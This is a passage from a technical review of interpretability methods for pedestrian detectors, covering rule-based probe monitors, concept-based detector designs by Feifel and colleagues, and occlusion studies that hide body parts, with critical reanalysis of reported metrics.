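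A probe's calibration depends strongly on the loss used to train it. Schwalbe and colleagues grouped the predictions of Mask R-CNN's probes by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and actual frequency in each group. The largest gap, averaged over the five body parts, was 0.15 with ordinary cross-entropy, 0.62 with the Dice loss and 0.88 with cross-entropy weighted as in Net2Vec. The last two losses are meant to compensate for the rarity of body-part pixels, but they distort a probe's confidence, so Schwalbe and colleagues trained the probes for their rules with ordinary cross-entropy.

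They then tried to improve the calibration further with a Laplace approximation. This method treats the weights as uncertain and places a bell curve around the best values, which is wide where changing the weights barely affects the training error. Averaging predictions over the plausible weights, rather than using only the best ones, lowers confidence that the data don't support. This takes little compute because the probe has so few weights. For probes trained with cross-entropy, however, it only reduced the largest gap from 0.146 to 0.140.

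Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated the probes but not the detectors' own scores, though the rule uses both. For the person masks made from boxes, the average gap was 0.044 in Mask R-CNN and 0.071 in EfficientDet D1. Some of this gap must come from the masks, since the corners of a box seldom show any part of the person.

### Finding odd cases and comparing networks

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on these two detectors with everyday photographs from MS COCO. They first used the rule to find odd cases. They ranked the images by how badly each one broke the rule, leaving out pixels with almost no alarm value, and inspected the worst ones by hand.

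Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an obstacle or the person's own limbs divided the visible body into separate parts. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, for example by an object or the edge of the picture. Possible remedies include adding training images of people behind poles and railings. The method seems readiest for finding weaknesses like these, and false alarms do little harm here because somebody looks at every image anyway.

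To compare networks, Schwalbe and colleagues averaged the rule's truth value over all pixels and images. In product logic without calibration, Mask R-CNN scored 0.992 and EfficientDet 0.982. Both scores are near 1 because most pixels show no body part, and an "if" statement is true wherever its condition is false. The shortfalls from 1 are more informative. By that measure, EfficientDet (0.018) broke the rule more than twice as much as Mask R-CNN (0.008), and it scored lower under every version of the rule they tried.

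However, a detector whose probes never find a body part would get a perfect score of 1, because it can't break the rule. So would a detector that draws one confident box around every picture. The score therefore means little without the probe scores and the miss rate. Mask R-CNN has better probes as well as better boxes, so probes that fail to find body parts can't explain its lead. But then the comparison mainly confirms what ordinary testing had already shown about the two networks. A case in which the score and ordinary testing ranked two networks differently would be more interesting.

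### Raising alarms while driving

The most ambitious use is a monitor that runs in the car and raises an alarm when the rule fails. It needs no labels during operation and adds only a few simple calculations per image. Because it works pixel by pixel, it can locate the problem, so the car could ignore alarms far from its path.

Schwalbe and colleagues scored this monitor on pixels and whole images, so their results don't measure the share of missed people it finds. They counted a pixel as missed if it lay inside a labelled person's box but the detector's person value there was below 0.5. For pixels, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen missed pixel has a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen other pixel. The monitor reached 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.85 for EfficientDet, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This test is easier than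 it sounds because many of the other pixels are plain background.

To score a whole image, they averaged the alarm values over each window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the size of a typical head in the data, and took the highest average. An image counted as faulty if at least half the pixels in any such window were missed. Of the 2,693 test images, 27.7% were faulty. With a window of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure would be 49%, and with single pixels it would be 95%, because hardly any predicted box matches its label exactly.

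The definition doesn't fit the problem of missed pedestrians very well. A box that is too small can make an image faulty even though the detector found the person. Missing a person whose box is 16 pixels wide or less never makes an image faulty by itself, because the box fills less than half the window. Schwalbe and colleagues scaled the images to 400 by 400 pixels for Mask R-CNN, and many distant pedestrians would be that narrow at this size.

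Two further measures describe the alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faulty images that get an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives each result for whole images, first without calibration and then with it. Schwalbe and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test images themselves, so those figures are upper limits.

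| Detector and logic | AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Boolean | 0.619 / 0.620 | 0.146 / 0.144 | 0.455 / 0.458 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz | 0.632 / 0.632 | 0.282 / 0.295 | 0.462 / 0.461 |
| Mask R-CNN, product | 0.632 / 0.632 | 0.244 / 0.243 | 0.466 / 0.465 |
| EfficientDet, Boolean | 0.671 / 0.676 | 0.421 / 0.411 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| EfficientDet, Łukasiewicz | 0.690 / 0.695 | 0.557 / 0.592 | 0.752 / 0.755 |
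| EfficientDet, product | 0.689 / 0.696 | 0.500 / 0.523 | 0.751 / 0.753 |

Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule uncovers a substantial proportion of detection errors, and most of them for EfficientDet. The results look much weaker when compared with a monitor that raises an alarm on every image. Because 27.7% of the images are faulty, such a monitor has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.277, which gives an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the best rule-based monitor for Mask R-CNN.

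For EfficientDet, the paper highlights a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. EfficientDet's scores fit a share of faulty images of about 58%. At that share, an alarm that flags every image already has a precision of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.74, and a monitor with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.60 flags about 95 of every 100 images. The result would be impressive if only 27.7% of the images were faulty, but that figure presumably applies only to Mask R-CNN. At 27.7%, the highlighted recall and precision would imply an AUC of at least 0.73, which is more than the monitor achieved.

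The monitor's alarms are more often correct when it raises few of them. For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues report a precision of at least 0.95 at a recall of at least 0.1, so at least 19 out of 20 alarms were correct, but the monitor missed up to nine in ten faulty images. It could be useful as one safeguard among several. An alarm also suggests that the detector encoded a body part but did not turn it into a detection.

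Fuzzy logic improved the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 and the best F1 by at most about 0.01. It helped much more at the untuned threshold of 0.5, where Łukasiewicz logic nearly doubled Mask R-CNN's F1, from 0.146 to 0.282. An engineer who can tune the threshold on suitable images therefore gains little from fuzzy logic. Calibration added less than 0.01 to the AUC. At the untuned threshold, it raised EfficientDet's F1 by up to 0.035 but slightly lowered the Boolean results.

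### The reverse rule

The hazards Schwalbe lists include missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end crash. The rule for unnecessary braking is "A person should have a body part". For each predicted box, the monitor checks whether any pixel in it shows a body part. Schwalbe and colleagues counted a confident person detection as false if labelled people covered less than 20% of its box.

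With calibrated product logic, the AUC for finding false boxes was 0.93 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet, far higher than for missed people. But false boxes were rare, at 1.6% and 0.03%, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.08. Boolean logic did better for EfficientDet, reaching 0.12 at its best threshold. Schwalbe and colleagues report much better results on large boxes and recommend using the rule to select images for manual inspection.

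These results all come from two detectors, one collection of everyday photographs and two closely related rules. The University of Lübeck's *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, a proposed thesis topic from the institute where Schwalbe now works, describes the method as demonstrated only on "a very small setup". It proposes testing the method on other architectures and on driving data, and measuring the number of false alarms per error found. It also raises the more basic question of how many detector failures break a known rule at all. The related *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) tries to make networks more robust by searching for violations of concept-based properties.

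### A monitor outside the detector

The rule-based monitor depends on the detector it checks. If a dark coat leaves no trace in the activations, the probe has nothing to find, and the monitor stays silent. A separate network could avoid this shared weakness. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, built such a monitor, which uses only the camera image and the detector's boxes:

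1. It cuts the contents of a box out of the image and scales them to a standard size.
2. A filter turns this crop into a picture of edges, largely independent of colour and lighting.
3. A small network scores the crop for ten parts. Five belong to people (head, arm, torso, leg and hand) and five to cars (wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate).
4. A second small network predicts the object class from those ten scores alone.
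5. If the predicted class differs from the detector's, the monitor raises an alarm.

The third and fourth steps form a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores named concepts and bases its decision only on those scores. An engineer can see from the ten scores, for example, that the monitor rejected a "person" because it found no head, torso or limbs.

Keser and colleagues trained the classifier on the Broden images. It recognized 87.4% of people in the test images, compared with 89.3% for a version without the edge filter. When they added fog, snow, blur or noise, or changed the brightness, the version with the filter still recognized between 65% and 86% of people, while the version without it fell to around 35%.

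They then tested the complete monitor on YOLOv5, a general-purpose detector, with the MS COCO dataset, and on SqueezeDet, a detector for driving, with street scenes from the KITTI dataset. A "hallucinated" box overlaps no labelled person. "False boxes" also include those that overlap a labelled person too little, here with an IoU below 0.5.

| Person boxes checked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
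| YOLOv5, hallucinated boxes | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| YOLOv5, false boxes | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| SqueezeDet, false boxes, no further training | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| SqueezeDet, false boxes, after further training | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Without further training, the monitor missed nearly all the errors. Bad labels explain part of this. Keser and colleagues looked at more than 50 supposed hallucinations that the monitor had accepted, and in most cases the annotators had missed the person or marked them badly, so the monitor was right to accept the box. Some errors are also hard to detect from the crop alone. A box around half a person is correct if a car covers the other half but wrong if the detector misplaced the box, and the crop seldom shows which happened.

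The researchers then labelled SqueezeDet's boxes on about 3,700 training images as false or not and trained the monitor further on these. After this training, the monitor found 95% of the false person boxes in the other half of the data, and 28% of its alarms were wrong. For cars, recall rose from 0.07 to 0.56.

This is a good result for catching errors, but it weakens two of the design's advantages. The monitor is now trained on the mistakes of one detector, so a new version of that detector may require new labels. The labels also show only whether a box is correct, so they don't ensure that the "leg" score still measures legs. Keser and colleagues don't report how accurate the part scores are after this step.

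Even a perfect monitor of this kind couldn't show why the detector drew a box. Suppose one detector recognizes a woman by her head and legs, and another responds to the pavement beneath her. If both draw the same box, the monitor receives the same crop and produces the same result. Its part scores explain only that result, not the detector's output. The monitor can give good reason to doubt a detection, but when it confirms one, that isn't evidence that the detector used body parts.

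The check also cannot find a missed pedestrian, because without a bounding box there is no crop to examine. In the doctoral project plan *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) notes this limitation and proposes to overcome it by building the check into the detector's architecture.

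## Building body parts into the detector

Patrick Feifel and Frank Bonarens of the carmaker Opel, and Frank Köster of the German Aerospace Center, have argued since 2021 that body parts should be built into the detector from the start. Their goal, which they call inherent interpretability, is a network whose architecture and training make at least part of its reasoning understandable to people without an explanation added later.

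The case against attaching a probe after training is strong. The analyst can only discover what training happened to produce, and if the probe finds no legs, she can't add them. In his dissertation, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, Feifel points out that nothing guarantees an orderly internal structure unless training enforces it. Engineers who enforce it can write down the requirement first and then measure whether the network meets it. If it doesn't, they can change the labels, the architecture or the training and try again.

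Feifel adds that a measurement means more when engineers know which mechanism was supposed to produce the result. This is convincing when a network will be retrained, because a known mechanism gives some reason to expect the same structure again. It is less convincing for a single finished network, because how the structure arose doesn't change how good it is.

The idea draws heavily on aviation software standards. Under one of them, DO-178C, developers break each high-level requirement into low-level ones and trace those to the source code. Neural networks can't be fully traced this way because nobody writes their weights. In *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) tried to restore some of this traceability. They started from the requirement that the detector's internal representation be interpretable, derived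 six narrower requirements, and traced each to particular trained components and pieces of code. The trace covers only the last few layers. They accept that the earlier layers, which turn the image into activations and make up most of the network, remain opaque.

### Prototypes without names

Their first detector combined two existing networks. CSP finds pedestrians by marking the centre of each person on a grid and predicting the person's height. ProtoPNet classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are typical patterns learned in training. In the combined detector, each prototype is a list of numbers, the same length as the list of activations at one grid position. The detector compares the activations at every position with four prototypes and computes the centre score from the four distances, so it reports a pedestrian where the activations are close enough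 to a prototype.

Feifel and colleagues tested the prototype detector on CityPersons, a set of real street images with labelled pedestrians. They measured the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine score thresholds that allow between 0.01 and 1 false box per image. The detector's rate was 13.78%, compared with 14.90% for a simplified CSP without prototypes (15.52% in the paper's text) and 11.00% for the full version of CSP. Prototypes therefore didn't make the simplified network less accurate, but this doesn't show that the same would be true of the full version.

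The bigger problem was that nobody could say what the prototypes represented. In the dissertation, Feifel shows the five pedestrians closest to each of the four prototypes and concedes that their individual characteristics are hard to distinguish. An engineer can see that a detection came from prototype 3, but not whether the detector used the head or legs.

### Four vectors with names

Concept-based detection, which the three researchers also introduced in 2021, replaces the unnamed prototypes with one vector each for head, torso, arm and leg. Training now requires images in which every body-part pixel has a label. The dissertation describes the detector as follows:

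1. The main layers turn the image into activation maps with a quarter of its width and height.
2. Three small groups of layers read these maps and predict the centre of each person, the size of the box and a fine correction to its position. Together they give the boxes.
3. A parallel branch compares the activations at each position with the four body-part vectors and outputs a map for each part.
4. After removing duplicate boxes, the detector discards every box that contains no body-part pixel.

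For the comparison in step 3, let $z$ be the $D$ activations at one position and $c$ the vector for "leg". The detector computes the squared distance

$$\Delta = \sum_{k=1}^{D} (z_k - c_k)^2$$

and turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\mu - \Delta}{s} + \eta\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The detector marks a leg where $p$ exceeds 0.5, which happens when the distance is below the critical distance

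$$\delta^* = \mu + \frac{\eta}{\beta}\,s$$

(The dissertation prints a minus sign before the mean, but the plus sign follows from its definitions.) Suppose $\mu = 1$, $s = 0.2$, $\beta = 2$ and $\eta = -4$. The critical distance is then 0.6. A position at distance 0.3 gets a leg score of 0.95, and one at distance 0.8 gets 0.12.

Feifel's concept vectors are locations, so the score falls as activations move away from them in any direction, whereas a linear probe's score keeps rising as activations move further in the direction of its concept vector. He prefers scoring by distance because ordinary training with weighted sums allows two leg positions to be further apart than a leg and a piece of background, which makes "similar to a leg" hard to interpret.

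### Pulling together and pushing apart

To get compact groups, Feifel adds two terms to the usual training errors for boxes and body-part maps. The cluster loss is the average squared distance between activations at labelled body-part positions and the vector for that part:

$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{\lambda}{N^+} \sum_{\text{part } l}\ \sum_{z \text{ on part } l} \lVert z - c_l \rVert^2$$

where $N^+$ is the number of such positions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. Training can lower this loss by moving the leg activations towards the leg vector or by moving the vector towards them.

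The separation loss does the opposite for positions that don't show the part. Each of them contributes

$$\big(\psi(\Delta)\,(\delta' - \Delta)\big)^2$$

where $\delta'$ is a safety margin of three times the critical distance. The factor $\psi$ is 1 at the critical distance and falls exponentially to 0.0001 at the margin, so training concentrates on the positions most likely to cause confusion. With the numbers above, the margin is 1.8. A patch of pavement at distance 0.3 from the leg vector, well inside the leg region, contributes 225. At the critical distance it contributes 1.44, and at distance 1.2 practically nothing.

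Feifel applies this loss separately to other body parts and to the background, and gives the background version a hundred times the weight. Training therefore emphasizes separating legs from pavement far more than separating legs from arms.

### Did interpretability cost accuracy?

Feifel sets out to refute the common assumption that an interpretable network must be less accurate. He compares each detector with a baseline that has the same main layers. The prototype-based detector's baseline predicts only boxes, while the concept-based detector's baseline also predicts body-part maps, but with ordinary layers instead of distances.

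He uses two image datasets. Cityscapes, which includes the CityPersons labels, has 2,975 real images for training and 500 for validation. SynPeDS, which KI Absicherung produced, has 9,885 computer-generated images for training and 696 for validation.

He also adapts the miss rate to driving by counting only clearly visible people, either within 24 metres ("near") or between 24 and 48 metres away ("far"). He gives 24 and 48 metres as the stopping distances from 30 and 50 km/h, although the values he lists for reaction time and road grip give 22 and 45 metres. In the version below, only "ghost" boxes, which have no person close by, count as false detections. MDLA and HRNet are two designs for the detector's main layers.

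| Detector and images | Distance | Baseline miss rate | Interpretable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype-based, MDLA, Cityscapes | Near | 1.16% | 0.16% |
| | Far | 3.07% | 3.66% |
| Concept-based, MDLA, SynPeDS | Near | 2.71% | 2.44% |
| | Far | 1.95% | 1.69% |
| Concept-based, HRNet, SynPeDS | Near | 3.24% | 3.38% |
| | Far | 1.79% | 1.92% |

The concept-based detector does better than the baseline on all four of Feifel's metrics with MDLA, but slightly worse on three of them with HRNet, although Feifel writes that it does better on all of them. The comparison also depends on how many false boxes are acceptable. At 0.1 ghost boxes per image, the concept-based detector missed 2.06% of near pedestrians and the baseline missed 2.26%. When he allowed one false box of any kind per image, the concept-based detector missed more than the baseline, 1.92% against 1.73%.

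Differences this small could easily come from chance. Feifel reports one figure per configuration, with no spread over repeated training runs, and he picked the best version of each network using the same validation images he reports results on. When he retrained the box-only MDLA baseline and used his new measure to pick the version, its near miss rate fell from 2.61% to 1.16%, a larger change than any in the table.

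The prototype-based detector's 0.16% is especially fragile. The Cityscapes validation images contain 416 clearly visible pedestrians near the camera, so missing just one gives a miss rate of 0.24%. The average can be lower than that only if the detector missed nobody at some of the nine thresholds. A geometric mean uses logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the evaluation must have replaced the zeros with a small number. The result depends heavily on that number.

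The dissertation's tables omit a much less favourable comparison. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts*, trained all three kinds of detector on labelled real images. The log-average miss rate on CityPersons was 9.6% for the box-only baseline, 9.0% for the baseline with body-part maps and 14.2% for the concept-based detector. The concept-based detector also scored an IoU of exactly 0 for heads, although it did well on the other three parts. Training had evidently gone wrong for heads, so the extra misses may come from a fault that better settings would fix. Adding a block of layers called a stacked hourglass reduced the miss rate only to 13.3%.

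Making the detector interpretable reduced detection performance little or not at all on generated images, but reduced it considerably in the one published comparison of the concept-based detector on labelled real images. The result on real images matters more for a car.

### Learning from generated images

Labelling body parts by hand is expensive, while a computer that generates a street scene can label every pixel automatically. But detectors trained on generated scenes usually do badly on real ones. The 2023 paper examines whether grouping activations by body part reduces this problem, on the reasoning that both kinds of image contain the same body parts.

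The detectors first trained only on labelled generated images. On real images, the concept-based detector had a miss rate of 34.0%, compared with 35.6% for the baseline with body-part maps and 39.6% for the box-only baseline. The first two figures are for detectors with the hourglass block. Without it, the concept-based detector was the worst of the three, at 41.0%.

Feifel and colleagues then painted random textures over bodies and backgrounds in the training images, so that the detector would respond more to shape, and raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training. These changes lowered the miss rate from 34.0% to 28.7%.

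Finally, they added real images without labels. A frozen copy of the detector predicted boxes and body parts in these images. A second copy then trained on both the labelled generated images and the real images, using the frozen copy's confident predictions as labels for the real ones. The final detector uses a running average of the second copy's weights. It reached 23.0%, much better than 39.6% but still more than twice the 9.6% of the box-only baseline trained on labelled real images.

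The dissertation repeats the experiment using the measures for driving. When trained only on generated images, the concept-based detector missed 9.98% of near pedestrians in real images, and the baseline with body-part maps missed 11.74%. Training with unlabelled real images as well reduced the concept-based detector's miss rate to 3.09%. The baseline trained with real labels missed 0.24%.

The body-part maps improved more. For near pedestrians in real images, their average IoU was 0.60 in the concept-based detector and 0.48 in the baseline, before either had trained on real images. This is the best evidence that the distance-based design helps. We can't tell how much the design contributes to the later gains, because neither publication reports results for a baseline given the same training on unlabelled images.

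### Assurance metrics

Miss rates measure how often a detector fails to find pedestrians. Feifel also proposes two kinds of "assurance metrics" to measure the weakness inside the network and show that the design has reduced it.

Segmentation quality is the IoU between predicted and labelled body parts. On near pedestrians in SynPeDS, the concept-based detector with MDLA scored 0.88 for heads, 0.90 for torsos, 0.85 for arms and 0.92 for legs. Feifel's baseline scored almost as well, with 0.88, 0.88, 0.83 and 0.91 for the same parts. The high scores therefore come mainly from training on body-part labels, and any detector with a body-part output could reach similar scores. Schwalbe's probes never exceeded 0.28 on a driving detector, though her stick-figure labels and everyday photographs made the task much harder.

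Cluster quality concerns the distances themselves. Let $A$ be the distance from the body-part vector within which 99% of that part's positions lie, and $B$ the distance beyond which 99% of background positions lie. Then

$$\text{cluster quality} = \frac{B - A}{\max(A, B)}$$

A value near 1 means a wide gap between the part and the background, and a negative value means that they overlap. Averaged over the four parts, the concept-based detector scored 0.91 and the baseline −0.19. (The baseline has no body-part vectors, so Feifel used the average activations of each part instead.)

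The contrast is striking, but the figures are inconsistent. Feifel also gives a more lenient version of the score, with 50% in place of 99%. That can only make $A$ smaller and $B$ larger, so the score can't fall. The baseline's score rises to 0.52, but the concept-based detector's falls to 0.85. Either the stated definition or some of the numbers must be wrong, which matters because the metric is meant to provide verifiable evidence. The improvement was more modest on the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well groups separate, which rose from 0.10 to 0.29 out of a maximum of 1.

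Cluster quality also compares each part only with the background, so a detector that completely mixed up arms and legs could still get a high score.

To support the separation, Feifel tests whether correctly recognized body-part positions and random background positions differ in their distances, and finds a significant difference for every part. But a position counts as correctly recognized only if it lies within the critical distance, so almost any network that recognizes body parts this way would show such a difference.

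Changing the images was a more informative check. Shifting the colours lowered the strict cluster quality by 0.11, while changes in brightness, contrast and saturation lowered it by at most 0.02. Of these changes, only those in brightness had been part of training.

### What else the activations can carry

The main objection to designs of this kind is information leakage. It can affect even a concept bottleneck model, like the one in Keser and colleagues' monitor, because concept scores are graded numbers and can encode more than the named concept. If training pushes the leg score to 0.95 for legs on a pavement and 0.85 for legs elsewhere, later layers can use the difference to detect the pavement. The scene can then influence the result even though the model appears to rely only on body parts.

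The concept-based detector is even more exposed, because it doesn't use the body-part scores to predict boxes. The layers that predict boxes use the activation maps directly, in parallel with the body-part branch. If the activation maps contain information about pavements, those layers can use it, however accurate the leg map is.

The cluster loss doesn't prevent this. In the 2023 version, each position has 64 activations. Two leg positions can be equally far from the leg vector but in different directions, one for legs on pavement and one for legs on grass. Their leg scores are identical, but the layers that predict boxes can still produce different outputs for them. Tighter clusters make the difference between the positions smaller, but larger weights in those layers can amplify it.

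Only the rule in step 4 connects the two branches. It guarantees that every box contains at least one pixel that the detector labels as a body part, which should remove some ghost boxes on empty pavement. It can't add a box for a pedestrian the detector missed, even if the body-part map shows both legs clearly. Like Keser's external monitor, it also can't show whether the detector responded to the body or to the pavement.

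The earlier prototype-based detector handles this point better because its centre score depends only on the distances to four prototypes, although the size of the box still comes straight from the activations. However, its prototypes have no clear meaning. The argument needs a detector that has named vectors and decides whether to report a pedestrian only through them, and neither detector has both properties.

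The separation loss helps with a different kind of leakage, in which the body-part maps mark a patch of pavement as a leg. Good segmentation of real images after training on generated ones is also evidence against this leakage, because a "leg" vector that had mostly learned the look of computer-generated pavements would probably have failed on real images. Both support the claim that the body-part maps show body parts. Segmentation quality, cluster quality and the significance test also concern those maps, and none of them measures what determines the detector's boxes.

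Feifel could measure how much the detector relies on legs by changing the activations at leg positions, for example by moving them away from the leg vector. He would then record how far the pedestrian score falls compared with an equally large change in another direction. He also suggests, as future work, adding a module that assembles each person from the detected parts and matches the result to a box. If the boxes came from that module alone, a detector that found no body parts could not report a pedestrian. Yes-or-no maps would be the best input for the module, because graded scores could carry more information about the pavement.

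## Hiding body parts in the image and watching the detector

Probes and built-in body-part vectors both require an analyst to interpret the network's activations. A simpler way to test whether a detector depends on legs is to hide the legs in the image, run the detector again and compare the two results.

Hiding a pedestrian's legs in the image shows how much the detector's boxes and scores, which the car acts on, depend on them. For example, the pedestrian's score might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. Neither a good probe score nor an accurate body-part map shows this dependence. The analyst doesn't have to choose a layer, and the network doesn't have to encode legs in a form that a linear probe could read. She doesn't need access to the network's internals either, so a carmaker could test a supplier's sealed software this way and compare detectors with entirely different architectures.

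The test also resembles real street scenes, where parked cars often hide people's legs. An engineer can turn a requirement such as "detect pedestrians whose legs are out of sight" directly into a set of test images.

### Painting over pedestrians

*Semantically grounded explainability for pedestrian detection using anatomical proportions and grid-based visualization* (Galdi and Giot, 2026) describes a recent experiment of this kind. Galdi and Giot tested Cascade Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on the crowd scenes of the CrowdHuman dataset, on drone footage of people walking around two university campuses.

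For each labelled pedestrian, the researchers painted over a fixed fraction of the bounding box with the average colour of the covered area. They counted the top eighth of the box as the head and the bottom quarter as the legs, following the proportions of Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man. In two further versions, they covered the entire upper or lower half. They then ran the detector on each version and compared its boxes with the original labels.

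Their main measure is average precision, which summarizes how many of the detector's boxes are correct as it finds more of the people. A perfect detector scores 100%. They also report precision and recall for boxes with a confidence score above 0.3. The last two columns of the table convert these into counts per 1,000 labelled pedestrians.

| Hidden region | Average precision | People found | False boxes |
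|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.51% | 574 | 62 |
| Head (top eighth) | 81.98% | 551 | 79 |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.83% | 545 | 87 |
| Lower half | 68.37% | 497 | 120 |
| Upper half | 35.25% | 302 | 202 |

Hiding the upper half of the body reduced detections by far the most. The detector missed nearly half of the people it had found before, compared with about one in eight when the lower half was hidden.

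The reported average precision is 86.51%, but the detector found only 57.4% of the people, and average precision can't normally exceed the share of people found. The figures would be consistent if average precision also included boxes with scores below 0.3, although Galdi and Giot describe removing those boxes first. The regions rank in the same order on both measures, so the discrepancy affects the size of the drops more than the ranking.

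Some of the people counted as missed may still have been detected. With the upper half hidden, the detector found 272 fewer people but also drew 140 more false boxes. A box drawn tightly around the visible half of a person covers only half of the full label, so it can easily count as both a missed person and a false box. Up to about half of the 272 could be people whom the detector still detected but boxed badly, though the painted patches may also have caused some of the false boxes. For a car, a badly placed box around a pedestrian is much better than no box.

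Galdi and Giot also produced heatmaps with a method called Ablation-CAM, which switches off activation maps, weights each one by how far the detection score drops without it, and adds up the weighted maps. Averaged over pedestrians in full view, the heatmap was brightest on the legs, but the detector lost only 29 of its 574 detections when the legs were hidden. Someone who saw only the heatmap would have concluded that the legs were the most important part.

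Galdi and Giot suggest that the legs provide strong local cues, while the upper body provides the overall structure that keeps a detection stable. Another possible explanation is that deep activation maps are coarse, so a bright spot over the legs can partly depend on pixels higher up. Both explanations are good reasons to hide parts instead of relying on heatmaps alone. When Galdi and Giot hid the legs or the lower half, the bright area moved to the upper body, which suggests that the detector can use other parts when some are hidden.

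### Hidden joints in street scenes

In their comparison of eight detectors on European streets, Khoshkdahan and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They painted over nothing. Annotators had marked 17 points on each pedestrian, such as the ankles, shoulders and eyes, and noted whether each was visible. For every point, Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared people for whom it was hidden with people for whom it was visible:

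$$\text{gap} = \text{miss rate}_{\text{hidden}} - \text{miss rate}_{\text{visible}}$$

This is the equal opportunity difference, a measure from fairness research. For example, if a detector missed 35% of people whose left knee is hidden and 12% of people whose left knee is visible, the difference would be 23 percentage points.

At a score threshold of 0.25, the gap averaged 21.1 points for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 points for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and nose. Hidden legs were therefore associated with more misses than hidden arms or shoulders. The pattern held when Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, so the difficulty of seeing distant pedestrians doesn't fully explain it.

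These gaps come from comparing different people, whereas Galdi and Giot compared the same people before and after painting. A parked car that hides someone's ankle probably hides the knees as well, and perhaps the hips. The ankle's gap of about 22 points therefore includes the effect of other hidden parts and doesn't measure the contribution of ankles alone.

The small gap for the head is even harder to interpret. Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted a body point as hidden if an object, another person or the pedestrian's own body covered it. A man walking away from the camera counts as having a hidden nose and eyes, even though his head is in plain view. The detectors missed people seen from behind less often than people facing the camera, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The 4.7-point gap therefore mixes people whose heads are covered with people who are, if anything, easier to detect,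 so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the head disappeared.

### Why the studies disagree about the upper body

The two studies agree that hiding the lower body reduces detections and that hiding the head matters least, with the reservations just mentioned. They disagree about the upper body, but less so for similar detectors. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included a Cascade R-CNN from the same code collection that Galdi and Giot used. Its gap was about 7 points for a hidden knee and 5 for a hidden shoulder. For YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, the gaps were about 34 and 14 points.

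Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how much of the body is hidden. Galdi and Giot removed the head, both shoulders, most of both arms and the chest at once. On a street, a hidden shoulder often means only that the person has turned sideways, so the head, the chest and the other shoulder are still visible. Most obstacles stand on the ground, so they cover people from the feet upwards. Very few pedestrians have only their legs visible, so the street data provide little evidence of how a detector would handle them.

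The upper half is four times as large as the head region, so it's no surprise that hiding the upper half caused a larger drop than hiding the head. But size can't explain why hiding the upper half also caused a larger drop than hiding the lower half, because those two patches were equally large.

Viewpoint is an obvious possible explanation. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which introduced the drone footage, reports that the drones flew 5.5 to 6.7 metres above the ground with their cameras tilted by 45 to 90 degrees. Legs look shorter from above, but simple geometry suggests that the upper half of the box still doesn't contain nearly the whole person. Suppose the camera is 6 metres up and a woman 1.7 metres tall stands 3.5 metres away along the ground. The middle of her box then falls at a point on her body about 0.95 metres above the ground, instead of 0.85 metres as it would from straight ahead.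 The patch over the upper half therefore covers slightly less of her body than it would at street level. The fractions stop making sense only when the drone is almost directly overhead, because the head, shoulders and feet then nearly coincide in the image.

The training data offers a better explanation. *CrowdHuman* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes images with 22.6 people on average, many of them partly hidden. Each person has a box for the head, one for the visible region and one for the full body. In a crowd, other people usually hide someone's legs before the head and shoulders. A detector trained to predict full-body boxes on such images therefore gets many examples of extending a box from a visible head and shoulders down to hidden feet. It gets very few examples of extending a box from visible legs up to a hidden head, which is what Galdi and Giot's upper-half test requires.

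Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide some independent evidence that training data matters. They tested a small version of YOLOv12 before and after further training on CityPersons. At the 0.25 threshold, the gap for a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points, although the overall miss rate rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. Evidently, the same architecture can rely more or less on visible legs. Here too, some of the change may come from badly placed boxes rather than people the detector overlooked.

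Painting over the same regions in the street images and running the same eight detectors on them would settle the matter directly. The patches could follow each person's pose because the joints are annotated.

### Scoring body parts by random hiding

Researchers connected with the Lamarr Institute, a German centre for AI research, have done something close to this with a single detector. Their method doesn't use fixed fractions of a box, and it hides many combinations of parts instead of one at a time. As Günder, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Body Part Relevance Assessment for Pedestrian Detection*, describe it, the method works as follows:

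1. A separate network called BodyPix divides the pedestrian into as many as 24 parts. The analyst can merge these into 14, 10 or 6 larger ones.
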